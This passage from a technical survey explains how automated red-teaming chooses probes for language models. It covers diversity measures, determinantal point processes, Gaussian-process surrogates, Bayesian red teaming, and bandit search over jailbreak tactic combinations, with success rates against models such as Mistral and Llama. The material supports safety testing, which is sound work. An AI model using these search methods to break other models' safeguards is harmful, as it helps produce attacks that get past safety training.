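When y repeats much of x, the two texts compressed together take up little more space than one compressed alone, so the distance between them is near 0. For unrelated texts, the distance is near 1.

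The researchers scored each order of testing from 0 to 100 by how early the failures appeared. A random order scores about 50. Compression distance scored 7 per cent higher than random order on average, a gain of three to four points that was statistically significant. Sentence embeddings brought no significant improvement. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Random order | Compression distance | Sentence embeddings |
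|---|---|---|---|
| Following a series of directions | 48.3 | 82.6 | 48.7 |
| Completing strings of brackets | 49.8 | 71.3 | 51.6 |
| Choosing the right order of adjectives | 48.8 | 64.6 | 36.5 |
| Putting encyclopedia entries into categories | 50.1 | 51.9 | 66.6 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 49.9 | 35.6 | 45.5 |

On some tasks, spreading the tests was clearly worse than choosing at random. Yoon and colleagues suggest that embeddings fail on tasks that are hard because of their symbols or structure, as with brackets. They leave open how to predict the right distance for a new task, and a tester with a new target model would have the same problem.

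Chen, Kuo and colleagues wrote in 2009 that a good distance should estimate how likely two inputs are to fail in the same way. Ordinary text distances can be very poor estimates of this. Huang, Sun and colleagues give the example of a program that checks dates. By most measures of text distance, "2019-01-31" is closer to "2019-01-3X" than to "1998-12-24", but the program should follow the same path for the two real dates and a different one for the string with the X. Similarly, adding one sentence to a refused request can turn it into a successful attack while barely changing its embedding.

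Yoon and colleagues also tried measuring distance only from inputs that the model had answered correctly. The program could then choose inputs close to known failures, and it found failures slightly earlier in 32 of the 46 tasks. They wanted similar failures because seeing several can help a developer spot a pattern. A red-teamer who already has many copies of one attack would want different failures, and should measure distance from failing probes as well.

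Farthest-point selection considers the whole pool at each step instead of a few random candidates. It guarantees that the largest distance from any prompt in the pool to its nearest chosen prompt is at most twice the smallest possible for a batch of the same size. To see why, let r be this distance after n prompts are chosen. The n chosen prompts and the prompt farthest from them are all at least r apart. In any other batch of n, two of these n + 1 prompts must share the same nearest member, and by the triangle inequality at least one of them is r/2 or more from it. The guarantee holds for straight-line distance between embeddings but not for cosine distance, which can violate the triangle inequality.

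Keeping gaps small is not always useful, though, because the rule favors extreme prompts. A garbled string or a stray piece of computer code tends to enter the batch before a second kind of ordinary request. Drawing a few random candidates at each step, such as ten, reduces this problem because so small a sample seldom includes rare oddities.

### Determinantal point processes

Farthest-point selection uses only each candidate's distance to its nearest neighbour and ignores differences in how worthwhile the prompts are to test. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets that favours dissimilar items. It accounts for the similarity between every pair of prompts and can also give better prompts more weight. It was first used in physics to describe particles that tend to stay apart.

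The process starts from a table L with one row and one column for each prompt in the pool. For a set S of prompts, let L_S be the part of the table with only their rows and columns. The probability of drawing S is

P(S) ∝ det(L_S),

where det is the determinant, a single number computed from a square table. For two prompts a and b it is L_aa · L_bb − L_ab². Each entry of L splits into quality and similarity:

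L_ij = q_i · q_j · s_ij,

where q_i is the quality of prompt i and s_ij is the similarity of prompts i and j, with s_ii = 1. The determinant then splits as well. It is the product of all the squared qualities in S, multiplied by the determinant of the similarities alone. If the similarities are cosines between embeddings, that second factor is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. Vectors pointing in nearly the same direction span a flat box with almost no volume.

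Suppose three prompts, a, b and c, each have quality 1. Prompts a and b are near-copies with a similarity of 0.9, and c has a similarity of 0.1 to each.

| Pair | Determinant | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 | 9% |
| a and c | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | 46% |
| b and c | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | 46% |

The pair a and c is about five times as likely as the near-copies a and b. Quality can outweigh this difference. If b were 2.3 times as good as c, the two pairs would be equally likely. Two identical prompts have a determinant of 0, so they never appear in the same batch. With cosine similarity and embeddings of 768 numbers, a batch can't hold more than 768 prompts, because every larger set also has a determinant of 0.

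A tester who wants the best single batch, rather than a random draw, would look for the set with the largest determinant. For a large pool an exact search is hopeless, so programs build the batch greedily. They start with the prompt of highest quality and keep adding the prompt that multiplies the determinant by the largest factor. For a prompt i and a batch S so far, that factor is

L_ii − L_iS · (L_S)⁻¹ · L_Si,

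where L_iS is the row of entries linking i to the members of S, and L_Si is the same list written as a column. The subtracted part is how much of prompt i the batch already accounts for. With a single prompt in the batch, the factor is simply q_i²(1 − s²), where s is the similarity between the two. If a, b and c had qualities of 1, 0.95 and 0.7, the program would start with a. Adding b would then multiply the determinant by 0.17 and adding c by 0.49, so it would take c, although b is the better prompt.

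In statistics, the same expression gives the uncertainty that remains about one point after measuring others. Kathuria, Deshpande and Kohli (2016) used this link in *Batched Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization via Determinantal Point Processes* to study searches in which a statistical model predicts the score of each untried point and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They showed that an existing method, which filled its batches by repeatedly adding the point with the most remaining uncertainty, was greedily maximising a determinant. They proposed drawing the batch at random from the determinantal process instead, and proved better guarantees for this approach. The random draws also did better in experiments on artificial functions, robotics and the tuning of learning algorithms. Their method does not rely on distance alone, since it uses the model's predictions to choose the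 first point and to limit where the others may lie.

### Distant prompts are mostly harmless

Prompts in a pool can differ in many ways, few of which make them dangerous. If failures are no more common among distant prompts than elsewhere, a spread-out batch of 40 probes sent to Perez and colleagues' chatbot would produce about 1.5 failures on average. By contrast, their trained generator had a high success rate but mostly repeated a single attack.

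Suppose a batch already contains one successful probe, and the tester has roughly estimated how likely three other prompts are to succeed. The last column gives the factor by which adding each prompt would multiply the determinant, using the estimate as the quality q. All the numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Similarity to the first probe | Estimated chance of failure | Factor with equal quality | Factor with estimated quality |
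|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded copy of the first probe | 0.9 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| Different attack | 0.3 | 30% | 0.91 | 0.082 |
| Request for a soup recipe | 0.05 | 1% | 0.998 | 0.0001 |

The tester picks the soup recipe when choosing by distance alone, the reworded copy when choosing by the estimate alone, and the different attack only when combining the two. The weight given to likely failures over distance depends on how the tester turns estimates into qualities. Using the square root of the estimate, for instance, gives distance more weight but still picks the different attack here. Bayesian red teaming, the method of Lee and colleagues, gets its estimates from a model fitted to the judge's scores for earlier probes.

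## Predicting which untested prompts will fail

Once a tester has scores for a few dozen prompts, those scores can guide the choice of the rest. A surrogate model is a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the judge's score for untested prompts. Lee and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a surrogate that also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The uncertainty matters because a prompt can be worth testing either because it will probably fail or because the tester knows too little about it to tell.

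### How a Gaussian process predicts a score

A Gaussian process treats the unknown scores of all prompts as draws from one joint normal distribution. Before testing, every prompt has the same predicted score, m. A function called the kernel sets how much the result for one prompt changes the prediction for another. A common kernel is

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)),

where d is the distance between the two prompts' embeddings, s is the standard deviation of the scores before testing, and ℓ is a length scale. At a distance of 0 the kernel equals s². At twice the length scale it has fallen to 14 per cent of that.

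Let X be the tested prompts, y their scores, and K the table of kernel values between every two of them. For an untested prompt x, the predicted score and its variance are

μ(x) = m + k(x, X) · K⁻¹ · (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) · K⁻¹ · k(X, x).

The prediction for an untested prompt is a weighted sum of the results so far, with more weight on results from similar prompts. The variance is the initial variance minus the part the tests explain. If the judge's scores are noisy, the tester adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K.

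Suppose that scores run from −1 to 1, anything above 0 is a failure, m is −0.5 and s is 0.5. Every prompt then starts with a 16 per cent chance of failing. The tester sends two probes: P scores 0.5, a failure, and Q scores −0.9. Dividing the kernel by s² gives a similarity between 0 and 1, and P and Q have a similarity of 0.2. An untested prompt U has a similarity of 0.8 to P and 0.3 to Q. The weights on the two results solve

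w_P + 0.2 · w_Q = 0.8

0.2 · w_P + w_Q = 0.3,

so w_P is 0.77 and w_Q is 0.15. P scored 1.0 above the starting prediction and Q scored 0.4 below it, which gives

μ(U) = −0.5 + 0.77 × 1.0 − 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.21

σ²(U) = 0.25 × (1 − 0.77 × 0.8 − 0.15 × 0.3) = 0.085.

The standard deviation is 0.29, and U now has a 77 per cent chance of failing. The same calculation for two other prompts gives very different results:

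| Untested prompt | Similarity to P | Similarity to Q | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 77% |
| V | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.45 | 0.50 | 18% |
| W | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.84 | 0.22 | under 0.01% |

V resembles neither probe, so the prediction for it has hardly changed. W is close to the harmless probe Q, so the tester can safely skip W if the kernel is right.

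The variance depends on which prompts the tester has tried, not on their scores, as *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) notes. Before sending a batch of prompts, a program can therefore calculate how much the batch would reduce the variance.

### Choosing the next probe

An acquisition function turns the predictions into a value for testing each prompt next. Bayesian optimisation repeats a simple cycle: fit the surrogate, test the prompt with the highest acquisition value, and fit again. The best-known acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a prompt would beat the best score so far, f⁺, with any lower score counting as zero:

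EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)] = (μ − f⁺) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), where z = (μ − f⁺)/σ.

Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. With the best score at 0.5, expected improvement is 0.025 for U, 0.005 for V and practically zero for W. V's predicted score is far below U's, but it still has some chance of a very high score because its uncertainty is wide.

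With Thompson sampling, the program instead draws one random score for each prompt from that prompt's predicted distribution and tests the prompt with the highest score. If the draws are independent, V's score is higher than U's about one time in eight. Such reversals become rarer as results come in and the distributions narrow, so the program explores less without needing a schedule.

### From one maximum to every failure

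Expected improvement suits an engineer who wants the single best design, but it can rank likely failures too low for a red-teamer who wants to find many. For example, a prompt with a predicted score of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05 is almost certain to fail, but its expected improvement over a best score of 0.5 is practically zero.

One alternative is to map where the score crosses the threshold. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) defines this as sorting every point into sets above and below the threshold h. The program can sort by predicted score alone, as *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) does. This puts U above the threshold and V and W below it. An older rule sorts a point only if its whole credible interval lies on one side of the threshold. With 95 per cent intervals,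 that rule sorts W below the threshold and leaves U and V unsorted.

A program might next test the prompt whose side of the threshold h is least certain. The search may then get stuck on prompts that score almost exactly h, where more testing would do little to settle which side they are on. It also uses tests on borderline cases, while a red-teamer cares more about clear failures.

Active search has an aim closer to red teaming. It tries to find as many as possible of the few valuable items in a finite pool, using a limited number of tests. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) scores a search by the number of targets found. The greedy policy tests the item most likely to be a target, which here is U. The best policy also considers how each possible result would change later choices. According to *Amortized nonmyopic active search via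 deep imitation learning* (2024), the computation this requires grows as (2n)^ℓ for n items and ℓ remaining tests, so a pool of 1,000 with ten tests left would take on the order of 10³³ steps. However, *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (2012) proved that there is no limit to how much a policy that looks further ahead can outperform one that looks less far ahead.

Counting targets still rewards copies of one attack, so a search for varied failures needs a further term that makes copies less attractive.

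### Turning prompts into points

A Gaussian process needs distances, and the usual way to get them for prompts is to use embeddings. Lee and colleagues compute a sentence embedding c(u) for each prompt u and use the kernel

k(u₁, u₂) = σ² · exp(−Σᵢ |c(u₁)ᵢ − c(u₂)ᵢ|^ν / βᵢ).

Each number i in the embedding has its own scale βᵢ, and when βᵢ is large, a difference in that number has little effect. The program fits these scales to the scores it has collected. The paper's printed formula lacks the minus sign. Without it, the kernel would grow with distance, and the least similar prompts would have the most influence on each other's predictions. The paper also calls this a Matérn kernel, but the printed formula belongs to a related family, the powered exponentials.

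Next, the program must find the prompt with the highest acquisition value. Nobody can search all possible texts, so Lee and colleagues search a fixed pool. They took some pools from collections of human dialogue and made others by sampling questions from language models. The program can compute the acquisition value of every prompt in the pool because doing so does not require querying the target. This search can find only failing prompts that are already in the pool, so a second version of the method also tries small edits to the prompts.

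Other researchers avoid the pool by searching over vectors. *DRO-InstructZero* (2025) describes an earlier system, InstructZero, that searches for good instructions instead of attacks. It runs Bayesian optimisation on a "soft prompt", a list of numbers that a language model turns into a written instruction. Quite different vectors can produce similar instructions, so the kernel is a weighted average of the similarity of the vectors and the similarity of the instructions.

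### Bayesian red teaming

Lee and colleagues' method, Bayesian red teaming, gives each prompt u the value

f(u) − λ · Self-BLEU(u together with the failures found so far).

The first term is the judge's score. The second is a penalty for repeating the wording of known failures, and λ sets its weight. The program has to predict f(u) but can compute the penalty directly, so it subtracts the penalty from the predicted score and leaves the variance unchanged.

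The method also measures improvement against a different reference value, the highest value of min(f, 0) − λ · Self-BLEU among the prompts tested so far. Because f is capped at 0, one extreme failure does not raise the reference value that other prompts must beat. If λ were 0, the prompt with a predicted score of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05 would now have an expected improvement of 0.2, making this near-certain failure a good candidate for testing.

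The search runs as follows:

1. Send 50 random prompts from the pool.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to at most 1,000 of the results, mostly chosen by farthest-point selection.
3. Compute the expected improvement of the untested prompts and keep the top 200.
4. Put the best of these in the batch, then add nine more, each time taking the prompt that most increases the determinant of the batch's predicted covariances.
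5. Send the batch, adjust λ, and return to step 2.

Step 2 keeps the computation manageable, because the time needed to invert K grows with the cube of the number of results. Fitting all 20,000 would take 8,000 times as long as fitting 1,000. Step 4 follows the determinantal point process of Kathuria, Deshpande and Kohli. It uses the covariances that remain after the earlier tests, so it avoids prompts that resemble earlier probes as well as prompts that resemble each other. Expected improvement affects only the choice of the top 200 and the first member.

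The program adjusts λ by comparing the Self-BLEU of its failures with a target. If the score is above the target, the failures are too repetitive and the program multiplies λ by 1.01. If the score is more than one point below the target, it divides λ by 1.01. These steps are small, so doubling the penalty takes about 70 batches.

The editing version can replace up to three words of a prompt. For each word, a language model proposes up to 40 alternatives that fit the sentence, and the program keeps those with the same part of speech. A 20-word prompt could then have about 73 million versions with three words replaced, far too many to score. The method therefore uses two Gaussian processes. The selector predicts the highest score that any edited version of a pool prompt could reach, and picks the prompts to edit. The editor predicts the score of each version. It tries all the single-word changes,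 keeps the best, and does this three times, so it compares at most 2,400 versions of the 20-word prompt.

### What selection and editing gained

The main target was BlenderBot, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, and each method had 20,000 queries. The largest pool held a million questions that Lee and colleagues sampled from Bloom, an open language model. The last column estimates the share of each pool's failures that selection found, where the number of failures is estimated as the pool's size times the random success rate.

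| Pool | Random | Selection | Editing | Share of the pool's failures found by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom questions (1 million) | 0.8% | 10.3% | 39.1% | 26% |
| OPT questions (500,000) | 4.2% | 11.4% | 70.8% | 11% |
| ConvAI2 dialogues (116,000) | 1.1% | 4.3% | 44.0% | 67% |
| Empathetic Dialogues (63,000) | 2.8% | 7.0% | 41.3% | 79% |
| Adversarial dialogues (63,000) | 25.2% | 50.2% | 65.2% | 63% |

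Selection raised the success rate nearly thirteenfold on the Bloom questions. The gains on the dialogue pools look smaller partly because those pools had few failures to find. ConvAI2 contained only about 1,300, so even a perfect search could not have achieved a success rate above about 6.4 per cent. Editing could exceed that limit because it created failures that were not in the pool.

Self-BLEU, where lower means more varied, changed much less. On the Bloom questions it was 51.6 for random choice, 50.8 for selection and 48.6 for editing. The differences were small largely because Lee and colleagues set the target for selection just 0.1 below the random baseline and the target for editing 0.1 below the best rival method. The program relaxed the penalty whenever Self-BLEU fell well below the target. The search found many more failures without becoming more repetitive, but these scores don't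 show how much variety it could produce with a lower target. The penalty also largely misses paraphrases.

A much simpler method used a classifier to rank the prompts by their own offensiveness and sent the top 20,000. On the OPT questions it succeeded 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.4 per cent for selection by Gaussian process. The surrogate had missed most of this easy signal because it used only sentence embeddings. When Lee and colleagues added the classifier's score to the embedding, the surrogate's success rate rose to 52.5 per cent.

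Because the judge read the prompt and the reply together, an edit that made the prompt ruder could raise the score even if the reply stayed harmless. Lee and colleagues ran a stricter test that removed offensive prompts from the pool and allowed only inoffensive edits. The success rate of the editing version that also used the classifier's score fell from 41.2 to 15.6 per cent on the Bloom questions, and from 45.0 to 21.2 per cent on ConvAI2. Editing still clearly beat random choice, which succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on both, but its lead was less than half as large as before.

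Human reviewers also checked 500 of the edited probes from ConvAI2. The judge had flagged 224 as failures, and the reviewers agreed on 131, or 58.5 per cent. For a generator fine-tuned on known failures, they agreed on 28.1 per cent. Editing therefore collected proportionally fewer of the judge's mistakes than the rival methods did, although a search that maximises a judge's score can be expected to collect them. Including failures that the judge had missed, the reviewers counted 186 for editing and 48 for the fine-tuned generator.

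### Learning from other models' failures

Bayesian red teaming starts each search without information about which prompts tend to cause failures. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, instead learns the Gaussian process's m and kernel from earlier tests of other models. The system both estimates a model's average performance and searches for its failures.

The simplest version needs a fixed set of questions that other models have already answered. The starting prediction for each question is the share of those models that got it wrong. The kernel is the covariance of the results across models, so the method doesn't use the text of the questions. Suppose two of four earlier models failed the first two questions and passed the third, while the other two did the opposite. Each question then starts with a predicted score of 0.5, where 1 is a failure. If the new model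 fails the first question and the noise variance is 0.1, the prediction rises to 0.88 for the second question and drops to 0.12 for the third.

For questions without such a history, ProEval uses embeddings. One option is a linear kernel,

k(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′),

where φ(x) is a vector computed from the embedding and the dot stands for the inner product. With this kernel, the main calculation depends on the length d of the vectors instead of the number of tests, and adding a result takes only about d² steps. The speed has a price in a search for separate failure regions. If every prompt starts with the same prediction, the predicted score is a linear function of φ(x), so the predicted failures always lie on one side of a single flat boundary. The model cannot represent two islands of failure with safe prompts between them. In their experiments with embeddings, Huang, Zeng and colleagues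 used a Matérn kernel, which depends on distance and does allow islands.

One comparison estimated the error rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine benchmarks after testing 1 per cent of the questions. Estimates that used other models' results were closer than those from random sampling on all nine benchmarks. Estimates that used unmodified embeddings were closer on only two, which rose to four when a small network adjusted the embeddings to fit past results. Knowing which questions other models had failed was therefore far more useful than knowing what the questions were about. But a newly written attack has no results from other models, so a red-teamer often has only the embedding to go on. The comparison was also about estimating averages, and a surrogate that does this poorly can still rank prompts usefully.

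### Sampling from the predicted failure region

To find failures, ProEval gives each untested question the value

σ²(x) if μ(x) + β · σ(x) ≥ h, and 0 otherwise.

The condition keeps only questions that could plausibly fail, and the program picks the most uncertain of these. In the example with U, V and W and a threshold of 0, setting β to 0 leaves only U. Setting β to 1 also admits V, since −0.45 + 0.50 is just above 0, and the program chooses V because its variance is larger. The questions spread out only because the variance is small near anything already tested, as the formula doesn't compare a question with earlier failures.

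ProEval can also write new questions. It gives a language model the highest-valued questions from the pool as examples and asks for a harder one that is difficult for the same reasons. The new questions tend to copy the subject of the examples, so a third version first picks a topic, favouring those that have produced failures or that it has rarely tried. It then asks the language model for a question on that topic that is difficult in the same way as the examples.

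Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested these methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 100 questions per run and used Gemini 3 Pro to write the new questions. The questions were yes-or-no puzzles like those in the StrategyQA benchmark and school maths problems like those in GSM8K. The diversity score combines how evenly the questions cover topics with how far apart their embeddings are. These figures are for unmodified embeddings.

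| Source of questions | Failures, puzzles | Diversity | Failures, maths | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, random choice | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Pool, chosen by surrogate | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| Written without examples | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| Written from random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
| Written from the surrogate's examples | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
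| The same, with a chosen topic | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

Comparing random examples with the surrogate's examples is the cleanest test of the surrogate, because the writer's instructions were otherwise the same. The surrogate nearly doubled the failures on puzzles and more than quadrupled them on maths, but slightly reduced diversity. Choosing a topic helped less. On puzzles it cut the failure rate by more than a third while raising diversity by 0.03, and it found fewer failures than a writer with no guidance. That unguided rate of 30.3 per cent is odd, because the same writer managed only 20.5 per cent against Gemma 3, a weaker model. Against OpenAI's GPT-5, which was harder to make fail, topic choice with adjusted embeddings found failures in 18.9 per cent of puzzles, compared with 5.1 per cent for unguided writing.

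Gemini 3 Pro supplied the answers treated as correct, so its errors could distort the counts. The researchers checked 80 questions and found it right on 90 per cent. In five of the eight it got wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash had made the same mistake, so the system missed a real failure. All of this evidence concerns wrong answers; the study used safety benchmarks only to estimate average performance.

### Searching trillions of combinations

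*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) applies the same idea to attacks on safety training. It builds on WildTeaming, which has about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics for getting past a model's safeguards. WildTeaming picks a request and some tactics at random and has an attack generator combine them into a probe. One request and two tactics allow more than 8 trillion combinations. The paper's main experiments used a single tactic, which still allows about 670 million.

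Zymet and colleagues use a small neural network with Thompson sampling instead of a Gaussian process. They embed each request and tactic as 768 numbers, then compress each embedding to ten with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. For a request paired with one tactic, the network receives 20 numbers and has 2,201 adjustable weights. In each of 10,000 rounds, the program draws 500 random combinations, samples a score for each and sends the highest-scoring one to the attack generator. The target replies, a judge marks the result as 0 or 1, and the program adjusts the network. The program never reuses a successful combination, so it can benefit from a success only by finding similar combinations.

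Thompson sampling needs an uncertainty as well as a prediction. The network's output supplies the mean, and the variance is

σ²(x) = c · Σᵢ gᵢ(x)²/Uᵢ,

where gᵢ(x) is how fast the output changes when weight i changes. Each Uᵢ starts at c and grows by gᵢ² whenever the program tests a combination. Weights that past tests have relied on heavily therefore add little uncertainty. The number c controls how long the uncertainty lasts. With a single weight and g equal to 1, the variance after n tests is c/(c + n). After nine tests it is 0.1 if c is 1, but only about 0.001 if c is 0.01. A small c makes the program settle early on whatever has worked.

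Zymet and colleagues compared an exploring setting, where c was 1, to an exploiting setting, where c was 0.1 for Mistral 7B and 0.01 for the two Llama models. Similarity here means the average cosine between the embeddings of successful attacks.

| Target model | Random: success, similarity | Exploring: success, similarity | Exploiting: success, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2%, 0.271 | 36.3%, 0.270 | 56.7%, 0.336 |
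| Llama 3 70B | 8.8%, 0.262 | 15.5%, 0.265 | 45.0%, 0.352 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3%, 0.266 | 24.7%, 0.269 | 55.8%, 0.353 |

The exploring setting raised success by between a third and three quarters and left the similarity almost unchanged. The exploiting setting produced far more successes, but they were more alike. Against Llama 3, random combination had 876 successes covering 864 different requests. Exploiting had 4,500 successes but covered only 188 more requests, 1,052 in total. Exploring covered 1,321 requests with 1,552 successes, so it was better for covering different harms despite its much lower success rate.

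The averages also understate how much the exploiting search had narrowed by the end. Against Mistral, the similarity among its first 500 successes was 0.258, about the same as for random combination, but it reached 0.417 in the last group. The exploring search stayed between 0.262 and 0.285 throughout. The exploiting search narrowed mostly in its topics and kept using a wide range of tactics. The method has no term that rewards variety, so only the remaining uncertainty keeps it from concentrating on what works.

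Some of what the network learned transferred to another target. When Zymet and colleagues trained it on Mistral and then used it on Llama 3 without further training, its success rate was 18.4 per cent with the exploring setting and 25.4 per cent with the exploiting setting, compared with 8.8 per cent for random combination. This fits ProEval's finding that models share many of their failures.

### The choice of embedding

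A surrogate can generalise from one success to another only if the embedding puts attacks with similar chances of success close together. Zymet and colleagues tested this by changing the embeddings while keeping the exploiting setting and the target model, Mistral, the same. BERT is a language model trained to fill in missing words. SBERT adds further training on pairs of texts to such models, so that sentences with similar meanings have embeddings close together and other sentences have embeddings further apart. The network learned faster and reached a higher success rate with SBERT embeddings than with BERT embeddings produced by either of two methods. Compressing the SBERT embeddings to ten numbers worked better than compressing them to 50, probably because the network had few results to learn from.

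This is fairly direct evidence that closeness in meaning helps predict which attacks will succeed, at least for one target model. The network's task was hard because it received only the request and the tactic, not the wording that the attack generator produced from them. But the comparison measured only success. An embedding that helps a program find more attacks like its last success could just as easily speed up the narrowing seen with the exploiting setting.

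## Penalising the surroundings of prompts already chosen

A batch of prompts taken from the top of one ranking tends to fill with paraphrases, because the program chooses every prompt before getting the results that would change the ranking.

In principle, the program could allow for every result the earlier probes might give. For the tenth probe in a batch, the nine earlier pass-or-fail results have 512 possible combinations, and the program would have to update the surrogate and choose a probe for each one. Continuous scores have infinitely many combinations. *Batch Bayesian Optimization via Local Penalization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2015) notes that the exact calculation is intractable even for small batches, so programs use substitutes that need less computation.

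Randomness is the simplest substitute. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling for batches because independent random draws from the surrogate naturally differ. But the draws differ only while the surrogate is uncertain. *B3O* (2026) found that, on three standard test functions, the average distance between points in such batches dropped rapidly in the early rounds, which suggests the draws were gathering on a few peaks.

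### Inserting guessed results

After choosing a probe, a program can also add a made-up score for it to the data, update the Gaussian process and choose the next probe without waiting for the real result. In the Kriging believer method, the made-up score is the Gaussian process's prediction. (Kriging is an older name for prediction with a Gaussian process.) In the constant liar method, it is a fixed number, such as the best score so far.

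Adding the predicted score for a probe x_j leaves every other predicted score unchanged, but reduces the uncertainty nearby. The variance for another prompt x becomes

σ²(x) − c(x, x_j)² / (σ²(x_j) + noise variance),

where c is the covariance between the two scores that remains after the real tests. Nagaswetha and Pathak (2026), in *Efficient Conditioning*, calculate that a probe far from earlier tests removes at least half of the variance within about 0.83 length scales. They prove that a batch then contains no repeats, provided that more uncertainty never lowers a prompt's acquisition value.

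Ranking prompts by their chance of failure breaks that condition. The prompt U from the earlier example had a predicted score of 0.21, a standard deviation of 0.29 and a 77 per cent chance of failing. If a paraphrase has the same figures, and the remaining errors in the two predictions have a correlation of 0.9, treating U's predicted score as an observed result cuts the paraphrase's standard deviation to 0.13. This raises the paraphrase's chance of failing to 95 per cent, which makes it more likely to be chosen.

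The method also depends on the surrogate. On a six-dimensional test function, Nagaswetha and Pathak used fixed starting points so that chance could not spread the batch. With a Gaussian process, the method placed two points 0.30 apart. With either an ensemble of neural networks or a random forest, it chose the same point twice. Adding a score to the data does not change a neural network's predictions unless the network is retrained. Retraining took about 250 times as long as updating the Gaussian process.

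### From a Lipschitz constant to an exclusion zone

Local penalisation, the method of González and colleagues, leaves the surrogate alone and lowers the acquisition function around each chosen probe. It rests on the assumption that scores cannot change arbitrarily fast. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two points,

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖,

where the bars on the right mean straight-line distance, here between embeddings. With L = 2, two prompts at a distance of 0.1 can differ in score by at most 0.2.

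Let M be the highest score that any prompt reaches. If a probe x_j scores f(x_j), the score must still climb by M − f(x_j) to reach M, and it can climb by at most L per unit of distance. The best prompt is therefore at least

r = (M − f(x_j))/L

away from x_j, and the program can ignore everything closer.

While it is choosing the batch, the program doesn't know f(x_j), but the Gaussian process gives a normal distribution for it with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The radius r then has a normal distribution too, with mean (M − μ)/L and standard deviation σ/L. The penaliser φ for a prompt at distance d from x_j is the probability that the prompt lies outside the exclusion zone:

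φ = P(r ≤ d) = ½ erfc(−z), where z = (L·d − M + μ)/(√2·σ).

Here erfc is the complementary error function, and ½ erfc(−z) is another way of writing the cumulative normal probability Φ((L·d − M + μ)/σ).

Suppose M = 1, L = 2, and the chosen probe has a predicted score of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The radius then has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. φ is about 0.00003 at the probe, 0.5 at a distance of 0.2, and 0.98 at a distance of 0.3, so prompts farther away than that are almost unaffected.

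### Choosing and penalising in turn

The program builds a batch as follows:

1. Fit the Gaussian process and compute the acquisition value of every candidate.
2. Estimate L.
3. Put the candidate with the highest value in the batch.
4. Multiply the value of every other candidate by its φ for the probe just chosen.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the batch is full, then test all the probes at once.

The acquisition values must be positive, because multiplying a negative value by a small φ would raise it. When an acquisition function can be negative, González and colleagues replace each value a with ln(1 + eᵃ), which is always positive and keeps the values in the same order.

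Continuing the example, suppose the chosen probe has an acquisition value of 1.00, a paraphrase 0.1 away from it has a value of 0.95, and a different attack 0.3 away has a value of 0.60. The penalty cuts the paraphrase's value to 0.02 and the different attack's to 0.59, so the method chooses the different attack next.

Neither L nor M is usually known. For L, González and colleagues take the steepest slope of the surrogate's predicted score,

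L̂ = max ‖∇μ(x)‖ over all x,

because the steepest slope of a smooth function is a valid Lipschitz constant. This estimate ignores the uncertainty of the slope. Where the program has few results, the predicted score is smoother than the real one, so L̂ can easily be too small. With L̂ = 1 in the example, the mean radius would double to 0.4 and the zone could cover the prompt that the program is looking for. An estimate that is too large makes the zones too small to matter.

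They set M to the highest predicted score or the highest score observed so far. A red-teamer whose judge has a fixed scale could set M to the top of that scale instead.

González and colleagues tested the method on a standard function whose minimum is 0, in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions and with batches of 5, 10 and 20, giving each program a fixed amount of time. Local penalisation did best in five of the nine combinations when paired with an upper confidence bound, an acquisition function that adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted score. In ten dimensions with batches of 20, this pairing reached 21 on average, while the next best method reached 386. The acquisition function mattered a great deal, since local penalisation with expected improvement reached only 1,249.

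Local penalisation saves computation by not updating the surrogate after every choice, which is an advantage under a fixed time limit. But when González and colleagues tuned a learning algorithm that was itself slow to run, the batch methods performed about equally well. Querying a large language model is also slow, so the saving would probably matter little in red teaming.

Nagaswetha and Pathak compared two methods that guess results, the constant liar and the Kriging believer, with a simpler penaliser, 1 − exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), which uses the kernel's length scale ℓ and needs neither L nor M. With batches of three on the six-dimensional function, where lower is better, the constant liar reached −3.02, the Kriging believer −2.83, the simple penaliser −2.60 and random batches −1.91. All three methods clearly beat random choice, but the differences among them are within the noise. The comparison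 did not test the formula with erfc.

### A near-certain failure barely repels its copies

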